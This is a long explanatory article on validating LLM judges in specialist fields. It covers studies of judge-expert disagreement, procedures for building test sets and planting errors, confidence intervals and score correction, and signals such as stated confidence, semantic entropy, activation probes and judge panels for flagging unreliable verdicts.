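| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee and the judge, GPT-4o, were much closer on language and style. The committee gave the drafts 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave each an 8. The committee warned that the best drafts looked like professional judgments until one read them carefully.

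Missing knowledge probably explains part of the 28-point difference on legal provisions. Some drafts cited articles that do not exist, which a judge without the text of the statute could easily miss, even if it had a correct analysis of the case. But the committee also objected that Bielik had only repeated provisions given in the exam question. The judge's instructions included the criterion that the draft use "existing, necessary and applicable laws". Repeating those provisions could meet this criterion, so the committee seems to have applied a stricter standard than the one the judge received.

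Three drafts on one case are too few to estimate how often this happens, and they provide no evidence about other judges. The committee's scores don't show how much its members disagreed, which could matter because examiners in law sometimes differ widely, as they did over the Thai essay. However, ordinary disagreement between examiners is unlikely to explain the gap between an 8 and an 85.

Noise is an even less likely explanation in one study of university coursework. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared o3-mini's grading with that of a graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant. On one part of a problem, the model agreed with the two assistants 100% and 97% of the time. On another, it agreed with each of them only 33% of the time, although they agreed with each other 93% of the time. The model may have misunderstood the proofs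 or the marking scheme, even though it was given the scheme and the instructor's solution.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 graders with PhD-level training scored them from 0 to 1. Where possible, two graders scored the work independently and a third settled disagreements. Seven judges graded the same proofs using marking schemes that the experts had refined.

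Four of the judges were clearly too generous. On average, their scores were too high by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. The experts failed 32.3% of the proofs and Llama failed only 9.8%, so even if every proof that Llama failed was wrong, its false positive rate was at least about 70% (22.5 of every 32.3 wrong proofs).

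These problems are easier than research mathematics, where a judge is less likely to have a reference solution. But judges and experts can disagree even on basic material. *GTBench* (2026) compared grades from GPT-4o, which had reference answers, with a human expert's grades on introductory graph theory problems. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when the candidates simply answered and 0.64 when they were told to reason step by step. Only one expert graded each answer, so the comparison cannot show how much of the disagreement was noise.

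In engineering, *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compared judges with human experts on sentences that models had written from sensor data for daily drilling reports. Smaller judges failed to keep track of numbers and technical terms, even with structured criteria. Larger judges were more consistent, but their reliability still changed considerably with the prompt and the method of combining scores. A fixed lack of knowledge would not by itself cause these changes, so part of the problem must be how the judges applied what they knew.

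### Ignorance, different standards and noise

These studies do not support a single figure for how much disagreement comes from missing knowledge. The finance and solar-cell studies changed only what the judge knew, by adding and removing reference answers, but none of the comparisons in medicine, law or engineering described here did this.

Several of these studies can separate noise from other causes of disagreement. The coursework study does this best, because the two assistants agreed on 93% of the work that the judge mostly graded differently, though they may have learned to grade from the same instructor. Rouillard and colleagues' second panel also gives a direct measure of noise, although a small one, and it shows that a judge with a reference can agree with one group of experts as closely as another group does. For the dietitians, noise could account for anywhere from almost none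 of the disagreement to more than two-thirds of it.

It is harder to tell whether a judge lacked knowledge or applied different standards from the experts. Scores for separate qualities help, and suggest that standards mattered more in mental health and knowledge more in dietetics. The experts' written reasons also help. The Polish committee's comments point to both causes, because whether an article exists is a matter of fact, while how much credit to give for repeating the exam question is a matter of standards. In mathematics, the judges had solutions or marking schemes, so poor checking is a more likely cause than either.

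Williams and colleagues point out that medicine often has no agreed definition of a correct answer, so a judge that disagrees with Rwandan clinicians may sometimes be closer to the truth. They also suggest adding Rwandan clinical guidelines to the judges' prompt, which would help test why the judges and clinicians disagree. If the judges' scores then moved towards the clinicians', the judges had probably lacked local knowledge. If the judges still found no demographic bias in any answer, they and the clinicians would more likely be applying different standards.

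## Testing a judge in a new field before using it

A judge that works well in one field may fail in another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers to MMLU-Pro questions in four subjects. The judges received the candidate model's reasoning, without the final answer letter or an answer key, and had to say whether it led to the right answer. The table gives the results for one candidate, Gemma 3 12B.

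| Subject | Mistral Large: correct passed | Mistral Large: wrong passed | Gemma 4 31B: correct passed | Gemma 4 31B: wrong passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 49.1% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Biology | 74.6% | 65.2% | 74.6% | 56.5% |
| Law | 86.2% | 72.1% | 76.8% | 37.6% |
| Engineering | 70.5% | 36.3% | 47.5% | 10.9% |

Anyone who wants to use a judge in a new field has to test it there, because neither its results in other fields nor its general reputation is much help in predicting how it will do. Gemma 4 31B was much stricter in engineering, where it rejected more than half of the correct answers, than in law, where it passed more than a third of the wrong ones. Someone who had tested it only in mathematics would not have expected either result. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that a high Elo rating (the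 score that ranks models on chat leaderboards) does not predict how well a model validates other models' work.

### Choosing the questions and answers

The test questions should be a random sample of those asked in real use. For an accounting firm, that means questions from clients, including vague and incomplete ones. Public exam questions are easier to get, but the judge may have seen them and their answers in training. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a test set built from public sources, such as medical licensing questions and a professional law exam. Such a set is reasonable for comparing judges in general, but less useful for deciding whether a particular judge suits a particular firm.

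The answers should come from the candidate that the judge will grade. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models' mistakes are easier to catch, so testing the judge on a weaker model's answers would make it look better than it is, even though wrong answers would be faster to collect. The candidate's wrong answers are often scarce. If it is right 90% of the time, experts have to label about 400 answers to find 40 wrong ones.

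With a limited budget, labeling many answers a few times is usually better than labeling a few answers many times. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes a simulation of thousands of ways to divide such a budget. Many items with few raters each worked best for measuring accuracy against a majority vote, but capturing the range of opinion took more than ten raters per item. The data covered toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive language, so the numbers may not hold for accounting. A sensible compromise is to have one expert label most answers and two label a random subset, to show how often experts disagree.

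The tester should set these answers aside before anyone adjusts the judge's prompt. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends refining the prompt until the verdicts consistently match human labels, then testing the judge on new inputs. New inputs are needed because a prompt tuned on 100 labelled answers will probably do better on those 100 than on others.

### Finding out what the judge can answer

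The judge should next answer every question itself, in a separate session, without seeing the candidate's answer. An expert then marks the judge's answers against a key to separate the questions it can answer from those it cannot, as in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

A judge may answer a question correctly by luck, so it is better to ask it several times and count the question as one it can answer only if it is usually right. The experts can mark the judge's answers mixed in with the candidate's, without knowing which model wrote which.

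### Expert labels before the judge's verdicts

Experts who see the judge's verdict first tend to agree with it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this excessive reliance on a starting value, called anchoring, in 1974. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before forming their own view usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. Overwork and time pressure make the effect worse.

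Anchoring can make a bad judge look acceptable. Suppose the accountants who label the invented judge's 100 answers see its verdicts first, and mark as correct 10 of the 25 wrong answers it passed. They now label 70 answers correct and 30 wrong. Agreement rises from 70% to 80%, kappa rises from 0.32 to 0.47, and the false positive rate falls from 62.5% to 50%, although the judge is no better. Those 10 answers are probably the most persuasive of the wrong ones, which are the most important ones for the test to catch. If the firm then uses these labels as examples in the judge's prompt, it will teach the judge the same mistakes.

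Experts should therefore label the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or explanations. If the judge will have a reference answer, it also makes sense for them to label some answers without seeing the reference, in case it is wrong.

Shankar and colleagues (2024) found that people refine their criteria as they grade, so experts who label answers independently may judge the first ones by a different standard from the last. To reduce this problem, they can do a small trial round, write down their criteria and start again. They can also list in advance the facts that a good answer must contain. For Abigail's lease, these would include that the low-value exemption is available whatever the length of the lease, that the expense is $7,875 and that $4,875 of it is accrued. The University of New Hampshire page also recommends having a language model look for such facts in the answers, an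 approach its researchers are developing. A judge that uses such a list would need to be tested separately from one that grades without it.

### Planting errors that only a specialist would notice

A random sample may contain few of the most dangerous errors, so the tester can add more by planting one in each of a set of correct answers. The altered answers don't need labeling, but a specialist has to write or check the planted errors.

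The answers are best kept in pairs, one correct and one with the error. A judge that passes both versions has missed the error, while a judge that rejects both is strict but may not have noticed it. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) uses such pairs, covering eight types of clinical error, to test judges of AI agents that work with electronic health records. The judges needed to see what the record system had returned, because the agent's final answer could hide the error. Models specialised in medicine were not necessarily better judges, so a specialist model needs testing too.

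The type of error used in the test matters. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* uses four types in equal numbers across 2,092 items. One turns a qualified statement into an absolute one. Another removes an essential condition, such as a contraindication or a jurisdictional exception. These two are good models for specialist errors because the text gives no sign that anything is wrong. An accounting version might state that a lessee can record lease payments as an expense, without adding that this applies only to short-term leases and low-value assets, whereas changing 9/12 to 8/12 in the calculation would only test arithmetic.

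The rest of the answer has to be consistent with the error. If an answer claims that no exemption is available but still gives an expense of $7,875, a judge might notice the contradiction without knowing any accounting. The wrong answer of about $8,030 is a better test because the calculation follows from the false claim.

For judges that grade against documents, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a way to create errors by changing the documents rather than the answer. A model chooses one value the answer depends on and rewrites every passage that states or implies it, so that the original answer no longer fits. The answer's wording stays the same, so its style can't give the error away. The change must pass five checks, including that a faithful answer would now be different. This method tests whether the judge reads its documents, but not whether it knows the subject.

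Language models can also help to check planted errors. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna checked whether each error in a medical answer was of the intended type, could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fitted the text grammatically. Clinicians also reviewed the errors. Assessing a known error is easier than finding one, but a model without enough knowledge of the field might still discard an important error as trivial. Such errors are the most useful for testing a judge in a specialist field, so in a small test it is safer for a specialist to check every planted error.

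Results on planted errors should be kept separate from results on the candidate's own errors. Results on planted errors show which mistakes the judge can catch, but not how many of the candidate's real mistakes it will miss.

### Error rates and the pass mark

The tester should set the pass mark before seeing any verdicts, because afterward it is tempting to choose one that the judge happens to meet. The pass mark depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A firm that screens accounting advice might accept a false negative rate of up to 40%, because an accountant can review the rejected answers, but require a false positive rate below 20%.

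A small test measures these rates only roughly. For a rate p observed in n answers, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for the true rate, is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The hypothetical judge passed 25 of 40 wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.47 to 0.76. The test should report the false positive and false negative rates for each group of questions.

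| Invented judge | Wrong answers passed | 95% interval | Correct answers rejected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can answer the question | 5 of 15 (33%) | 15–58% | 2 of 45 (4%) | 1–15% |
| Cannot answer the question | 20 of 25 (80%) | 61–91% | 3 of 15 (20%) | 7–45% |
| All answers | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47–76% | 5 of 60 (8%) | 4–18% |

This judge fails the firm's standard, because even the low end of the interval for its overall false positive rate is far above 20%. On the questions it can answer, the rate could be as low as 15% or as high as 58%, so the firm would need to test it on more wrong answers before deciding whether to use it for those questions alone.

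The pass mark should apply to the unfavourable end of the interval. Even if a judge passes no wrong answers, the test then needs at least 16 of them to show that the judge's false positive rate is below 20%, and 35 to show that it is below 10%. These figures assume that the answers are independent, so several answers to the same question count for less.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan et al., 2026) instead proposes keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is not statistically distinguishable from the experts' agreement with one another. Comparing the judge with experts is sensible, but a small test can miss real differences, so a bad judge is more likely to pass if the tester collects fewer labels. It would be better to set a maximum acceptable difference between the two levels of agreement and require the whole confidence interval for that difference to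 fall within it.

Raw agreement is a poor basis for a pass mark because it makes lenient judges look better than they are. *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, points out that testers commonly rely on it. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends statistics that correct for chance. If 95% of the answers were correct, the invented judge, with the same error rates as before, would agree with the experts 89% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) would be only 0.20.

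### Correcting a score

Once a judge's error rates are known, they can be used to correct its scores. The invented judge would pass 62.5% of the answers from a candidate that was always wrong and about 92% from one that was always right. Its scores therefore fall in a narrow range, and they are too high for any candidate whose true accuracy is below about 88%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

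true accuracy = (share of all answers passed − false positive rate) / (share of correct answers passed − false positive rate)

If the invented judge passes 80% of a large unlabelled set, the corrected score is (0.80 − 0.625) / (0.917 − 0.625), or 60%.

This estimate is much less precise than it looks. The formula divides any error in the measured rates by Youden's J, the share of correct answers the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, which is only 0.29 for this judge. With the 100 labels from the test, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 38% to 88% for the corrected score, however large the unlabelled set is. If those 100 answers were a random sample of the same candidate's work, the expert labels alone would also give 60%, but with an interval of only 50% to 69%, so the firm would do better to ignore the judge.

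If experts could label a candidate's answers directly, this correction is worth using only when the judge is quite accurate. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge that grades correct and wrong answers equally well must be right at least 85% of the time, even under the most favourable conditions. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

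Correction can still work well when there is enough labelled data. AICET reports that a regression fitted to five labelled datasets reduced the largest error in its estimates to 1.2%, about half that of the best combination of 14 judges.

### When the correction fails

A firm can measure the judge's error rates once and validly use them for every new candidate only if the judge's chance of passing an answer depends solely on whether the answer is correct. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the formula still works for a candidate whose accuracy differs from that of the one tested.

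The correction fails if the new candidate's wrong answers are more persuasive. Suppose the judge passes 75% of them instead of 62.5%, and again passes 80% of all answers. The true accuracy is then (0.80 − 0.75) / (0.917 − 0.75), or 30%, but the firm would report 60% if it used the old error rates. The judge passes 80% of answers whether the true accuracy is 30% or 60%, so only new expert labels could reveal the problem.

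Something similar happened in Fiedler's biology test. Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%, but the judge, Mistral Large, passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. Correcting both scores with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers made the comparison worse, giving 24.4% for Gemma and 57.7% for Qwen. The 95% interval put Gemma between 19 and 49 points behind, when it was about 5 points ahead.

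The main reason was that Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because Fiedler counted an answer as correct if its final letter was right, but the judge was supposed to reject reasoning that was insufficient to reach it. Still, a difference in how completely the candidates explain their answers distorts corrected scores as much as a difference in how persuasive their errors are.

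The safest remedy is to label some of each new candidate's answers. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each candidate, with its interval, and sharing error rates across candidates only where good evidence shows they are stable. He also got better results from prediction-powered inference (PPI), which takes the judge's score on the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between expert labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled ones. An improved version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative. It put Gemma ahead in biology, but by about 15 points, and most of its intervals still missed the true difference.

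### How many expert labels a judge can save

If every new candidate needs expert labels, the value of the judge depends on how many labels it saves. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the candidate can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

In their setting, experts label a random sample of the candidate's answers, and the judge grades those and any number of others. A correction method can be anything that combines the two and is right on average. Its precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels. With n labels, the best possible method is only as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would be without the judge. The theorem states that:

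if 0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with experts ≤ candidate's accuracy, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

Using the judge can then at most halve the number of expert labels needed. To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose a candidate gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers but also 50 correct ones. The judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time, matching the candidate's accuracy.

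- Without the judge, the variance of each label (a measure of how uncertain it is) is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.
- With the judge, there is no uncertainty about the 900 answers it passes. Each of the 100 it rejects has an even chance of being correct, which gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average over all 1,000 answers is 0.025.

Each expert label used with the judge is therefore worth 0.0475 / 0.025 = 1.9 expert labels used without it. The gain cannot be much larger because half of the judge's rejections are mistakes, and finding out which ones requires expert labels.

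The general proof is similar, with b as the candidate's accuracy. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the candidate, the average variance that remains after seeing its verdicts is at least (1 − b)/2. The variance without the judge is b(1 − b). Dividing this by the variance that remains with the judge shows that one label with the judge is worth at most 2b labels without it, which is less than two unless the candidate is perfect. For a candidate that is right 70% of the time, the limit is 1.4.

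Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest share of labels that a judge could save on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), MT-Bench and TruthfulQA. The saving was less than half in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. When Claude judged GPT-4, a slightly weaker model, the saving exceeded half in only 6 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but not beyond half for stronger candidates. These models were from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets its conditions.

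A judge may also fall short of the limit. The theorem does not apply to the invented judge, because it agrees with the experts 70% of the time and its candidate is right only 60% of the time. Even so, ρ² is only 0.13, so with the judge's help 100 labels are worth about 115.

There are ways around the limit. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate, each expert label can be worth up to four labels used without a judge. This is realistic when checking is much easier than answering, or when the judge has a good reference answer. The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample. In the example, they could save far more labels by checking only the answers the judge rejects, but they would first need expert labels to establish that the judge never passes a wrong answer.

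A judge's scores still need correction when its agreement with experts is high. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can give a score 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, it could rank two candidates in the wrong order even if they differ by almost 30 points.

### Screening judges without experts

Some judges are bad enough to reject without expert labels. DeShong and colleagues' study, from October 2026, describes a procedure for doing this before experts get involved, using an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five judges scored two small language models, each trained on three different amounts of data, on seven measures of quality. The procedure has six stages:

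1. Decide what to measure, and leave anything that a program can check to a program.
2. Look for missing, impossible or constant scores.
3. Compare judges that run on local machines with two commercial judges.
4. Check whether any judge favours models from its own family or from the source of the training data.
5. See whether the choice between the two models depends on the judge.
6. Have experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

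DeShong and colleagues carried out only the first five stages. The screening found some problems, including answers from one model that stopped partway through. It also kept them from overstating one model's advantage. That model led in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the difference was not reliable on any of the seven measures.

The third stage is the weakest. Two local judges passed because, on six of seven measures, their scores tracked the commercial judges' scores about as closely as the commercial judges' scores tracked each other. No one had checked whether the commercial judges understood dental hygiene. If they shared a false belief about it, this stage would favour local judges with the same false belief. The researchers acknowledge that judges can agree and still be wrong.

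One commercial judge also reported hallucinations that none of the others reported. These may have been false positives, or it may have been the only judge with enough knowledge of the field to detect them. Screening by agreement would count against the judge either way, and only an expert could tell which explanation was right.

Consistency tests have a similar limit. If a judge grades the same answers twice and changes its verdict on 20% of them, one of the two verdicts must be wrong each time, so its average error rate over the two runs is at least 10%. A tester can therefore reject an unstable judge without labels, but a judge that never changes its verdict could still have any error rate.

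Google's guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, has three parts: repeated runs, comparison with experts, and the use of several judges. Google suggests giving each judge a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that good writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. It also suggests running at least two models on the same output, partly to detect a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review. This can reveal a change, but two models with the same gap in their knowledge will continue to agree. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. That makes a panel's agreement less misleading, but it doesn't supply knowledge that all the judges lack.

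## Spotting unreliable verdicts one at a time

The tests in the last section give a judge's overall error rate, but they do not show which verdicts are wrong. Nobody will check every verdict when a judge grades ten thousand answers, so a signal that picks out the doubtful ones is useful.

Most available signals of an unreliable verdict measure how firmly the judge holds to it. They can detect errors that arise because the judge has no stored answer, since its verdict then tends to waver, but they mostly miss cases where the judge has stored a false answer and confidently repeats the same mistake.

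### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose the invented judge reports 90% confidence in each of its 100 verdicts and is right about 70 of them. It is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

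This judge has only one group, so its ECE is 0.20. If it reported 70% every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help decide which verdicts to check. A second measure, the AUROC, measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 if confidence never varies and 1 if every right verdict has higher confidence than every wrong one.

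Even a perfect detector of missing knowledge would leave some errors. If it flagged exactly the 40 questions that the invented judge cannot answer, the other 60 verdicts would still include 7 mistakes. The error rate would fall from 30% across all verdicts to about 12% among those 60, and someone would have to check the 40 flagged ones.

### Asking the judge how sure it is

Stated confidence is the signal that takes the least computation to get, because the judge only has to add a number to its verdict. The number can reflect doubts the model can express, but judges usually set it too high. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 judges on the 350 difficult pairs of JudgeBench. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.12 for Qwen3-235B to 0.74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o, which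 was right about half the time, had an ECE of 0.39.

The worst of these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was only 20%, although guessing between two answers should give 50%. The scoring may have counted a verdict as wrong whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's choice, and a judge's confidence in a single verdict doesn't measure whether its choice would stay the same after a swap.

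Stated confidence is also poor at ranking verdicts by how likely they are to be right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared GPT-4-turbo's verdicts with human preferences on chat answers and on summaries. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was about 0.55 on both, slightly better than chance.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct. They scored the replies with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Eight small judges averaged 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23. A judge that always replied "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the small judges' average and only slightly worse than Claude's score.

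A prompt can also offer a third verdict, "cannot judge", like the "Not sure" button that the human experts had in Krumdick and colleagues' study. The model then sets its own threshold for how confident it must be to give a verdict. This option could catch cases where the judge detects that it lacks a fact, such as the text of a statute. But a judge that overstates its confidence will probably use the option too rarely, and the user can change how often only by rewording the prompt. A numerical confidence score is more flexible, because the user can choose the threshold afterwards. There seems to be little direct evidence on how well judges use "cannot judge" in specialist fields, so a tester should count how many mistaken verdicts the option removes and how many correct ones.

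### The probability of the verdict

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When a pairwise judge is about to write "A" or "B", a program can read the scores behind those two probabilities, l_A and l_B, and convert them to a confidence:

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B))

If the scores are 2 and 0, the judge chooses A with a confidence of 0.88. Calculating this confidence takes almost no computation, but it requires a model whose provider reveals the scores.

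A probability near 0.5 means the verdict was close. In Jung and colleagues' tests, this signal ranked GPT-4-turbo's verdicts by reliability better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.64 on chat answers and 0.73 on summaries. But it was just as overconfident. With the weaker judge Mistral-7B, the AUROC on chat answers was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

The signal is probably less informative for a judge that reasons before it answers, because the judge has already argued for one side and the last token mostly follows from that argument. A judge that has just written that no exemption is available for Abigail's lease will put almost all its probability on failing the experts' answer. That high probability shows that the verdict fits the reasoning, but the reasoning may still be wrong.

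In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then asked it whether the answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "True". Large models were fairly well calibrated on suitably formatted questions, and did better when they saw several of their own attempts before rating one. A judge that grades one answer at a time can use the same method on a candidate's answer. The answer would pass with a "True" probability of either 0.55 or 0.99, but the 0.55 verdict would be sent for review.

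The 2022 result concerned models rating their own answers, and it has not carried over well to grading preferences. Jung and colleagues note that earlier work found both verdict probabilities and stated confidence reliable when there were few options, but their own judges were consistently overconfident.

### Repeating and reversing the comparison

A user can run the same prompt several times with some randomness and use the share of runs that return the majority verdict as the confidence in that verdict. Tian and colleagues used ten runs, so a verdict that came up eight times had a confidence of 80%.

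A few runs are not enough to detect an unstable verdict. A judge that is equally likely to give either of two verdicts will give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time, and five times in a row about 6% of the time. Ten runs reduce this to 0.2% but cost ten times as much as one. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was higher with repeated runs (0.47) than with the token probability (0.45) or stated confidence (0.39). GPT-4o often repeated its mistakes, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the solar-cell study.

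For pairwise judges, the usual check of swapping the order of the answers takes less computation. Suppose a judge knows which answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and picks at random, independently each time, in the other 40. It will get about 20 pairs wrong. If it sees each pair in both orders, it will be consistent on the 60 known pairs and on about 20 of the others, of which about 10 will be wrong. Sending the inconsistent pairs to a person would leave an error rate of about 12.5% among the rest, compared with 20% across all the pairs without the swap.

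Swapping the order of the answers works much better against position bias. If the judge always chose the first answer when it did not know, its choice would change in all 40 of those pairs, and the check would catch them. The check would miss any pair where the judge believed something false about the content, because that belief would lead to the same wrong answer in either order.

### Semantic entropy and the judge's own answer

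Repeated sampling is harder to use with free text, where two answers can have the same meaning and different wording. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning, then calculates how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is meaning c's share of the probability. With ten equally weighted answers, H is zero if they all mean the same thing and 2.30 if each means something different.

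In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues used this measure to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. They distinguished these from consistent errors caused by wrong training data, so the measure was not meant to detect stable false beliefs.

The entropy H can be useful for grading because the judge can answer the question before it sees the candidate's answer. If the invented judge gives Abigail's lease expense as $7,875 in seven runs and $8,030 in three, H is 0.61, and the user should be wary of its verdict on that question. This resembles the earlier test of whether a judge can answer a question, but it needs no expert to mark the judge's answers. However, a judge that applied the twelve-month limit in all ten runs would have an entropy of zero, even though an expert would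 mark all ten answers wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested this use thoroughly on judges. In a similar test, Jung and colleagues had Mistral-7B write 20 explanations for each verdict and measured how much they varied. The AUROC was 0.57 on chat answers and 0.65 on summaries, which is low for a method that needs 20 runs. Since the questions were about preference, the explanations could also have varied for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

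There is better evidence on spotting unreliability in models' own answers than in their verdicts. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) used 539 factual questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer. It tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models by discarding the most uncertain answers first and checking how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 means the answers were discarded in the best possible order, and 0 means the order was no better than random.

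| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Token probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All three measures worked best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. When a question has several right answers, a model's answers may vary even though no knowledge is missing. For example, an accounting question that lets the lessee choose between the full and the simplified treatment could produce high entropy that is a false alarm.

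Stated confidence did as well as semantic entropy on questions with one right answer, using a fraction of the compute. These scores are not comparable with the AUROCs for verdicts, but they suggest an experiment that would take little compute. Anyone testing a judge could collect its stated confidence in its own answer to the question, as well as in its verdict.

### Probes on internal activations

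A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. They may contain information about its uncertainty that is missing from what it writes. A probe is a small program that estimates that uncertainty from the activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate how likely a judge's verdict is to be right. They ran a judge on pairs of answers with known labels, recorded its activations at the last token, and marked each verdict as right or wrong. They then fitted the probes' weights, leaving the judge unchanged, to minimise the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the score if the verdict is wrong and 0.01 if it is right.

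The table gives the ECE for one judge, Llama 70B, on two benchmarks that the researchers had not used in training. RewardBench consists mostly of easier comparisons of chat answers.

| Confidence measure | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ten runs | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Probe | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The probe was the best calibrated on the difficult pairs and slightly too cautious on the easy ones. Radharapu and colleagues explain that overconfidence does little damage on easy data, because a judge that is nearly always right is close to the truth when it reports near-certainty. In a specialist field, too much caution is probably better than too much confidence, although it sends more correct verdicts to experts.

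A probe needs about a tenth of the computing of ten runs, but it also needs many labels and access to the model's activations, which most commercial judges don't provide. The training data came from a collection of nearly 23,000 labelled pairs, and few firms could collect that many in lease accounting. A probe trained on general questions might still work there, but JudgeBench is an easy test of this because its tasks are similar to those in the training data.

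Unlike repeated sampling, a probe could catch some confident false beliefs, because it is trained on verdicts that experts or answer keys have marked wrong. This would work only if the model's activations differed between false beliefs and true ones. The study does not separate errors by cause, so it does not show whether they do.

### Disagreement in a panel

Several different models can grade the same answer, and the user can treat any disagreement as a warning. If the models made their mistakes independently, agreement would be strong evidence. Suppose three judges give yes-or-no verdicts and each is wrong 30% of the time:

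- All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343.
- All three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027.
- They agree 37% of the time, and 0.027 / 0.370, or about 7%, of their unanimous verdicts are wrong.

If the three judges share the same false beliefs, they agree every time and 30% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, so the panel is no more reliable than a single judge. If only half of each judge's errors come from shared beliefs and the rest are independent, about 25% of the unanimous verdicts are still wrong.

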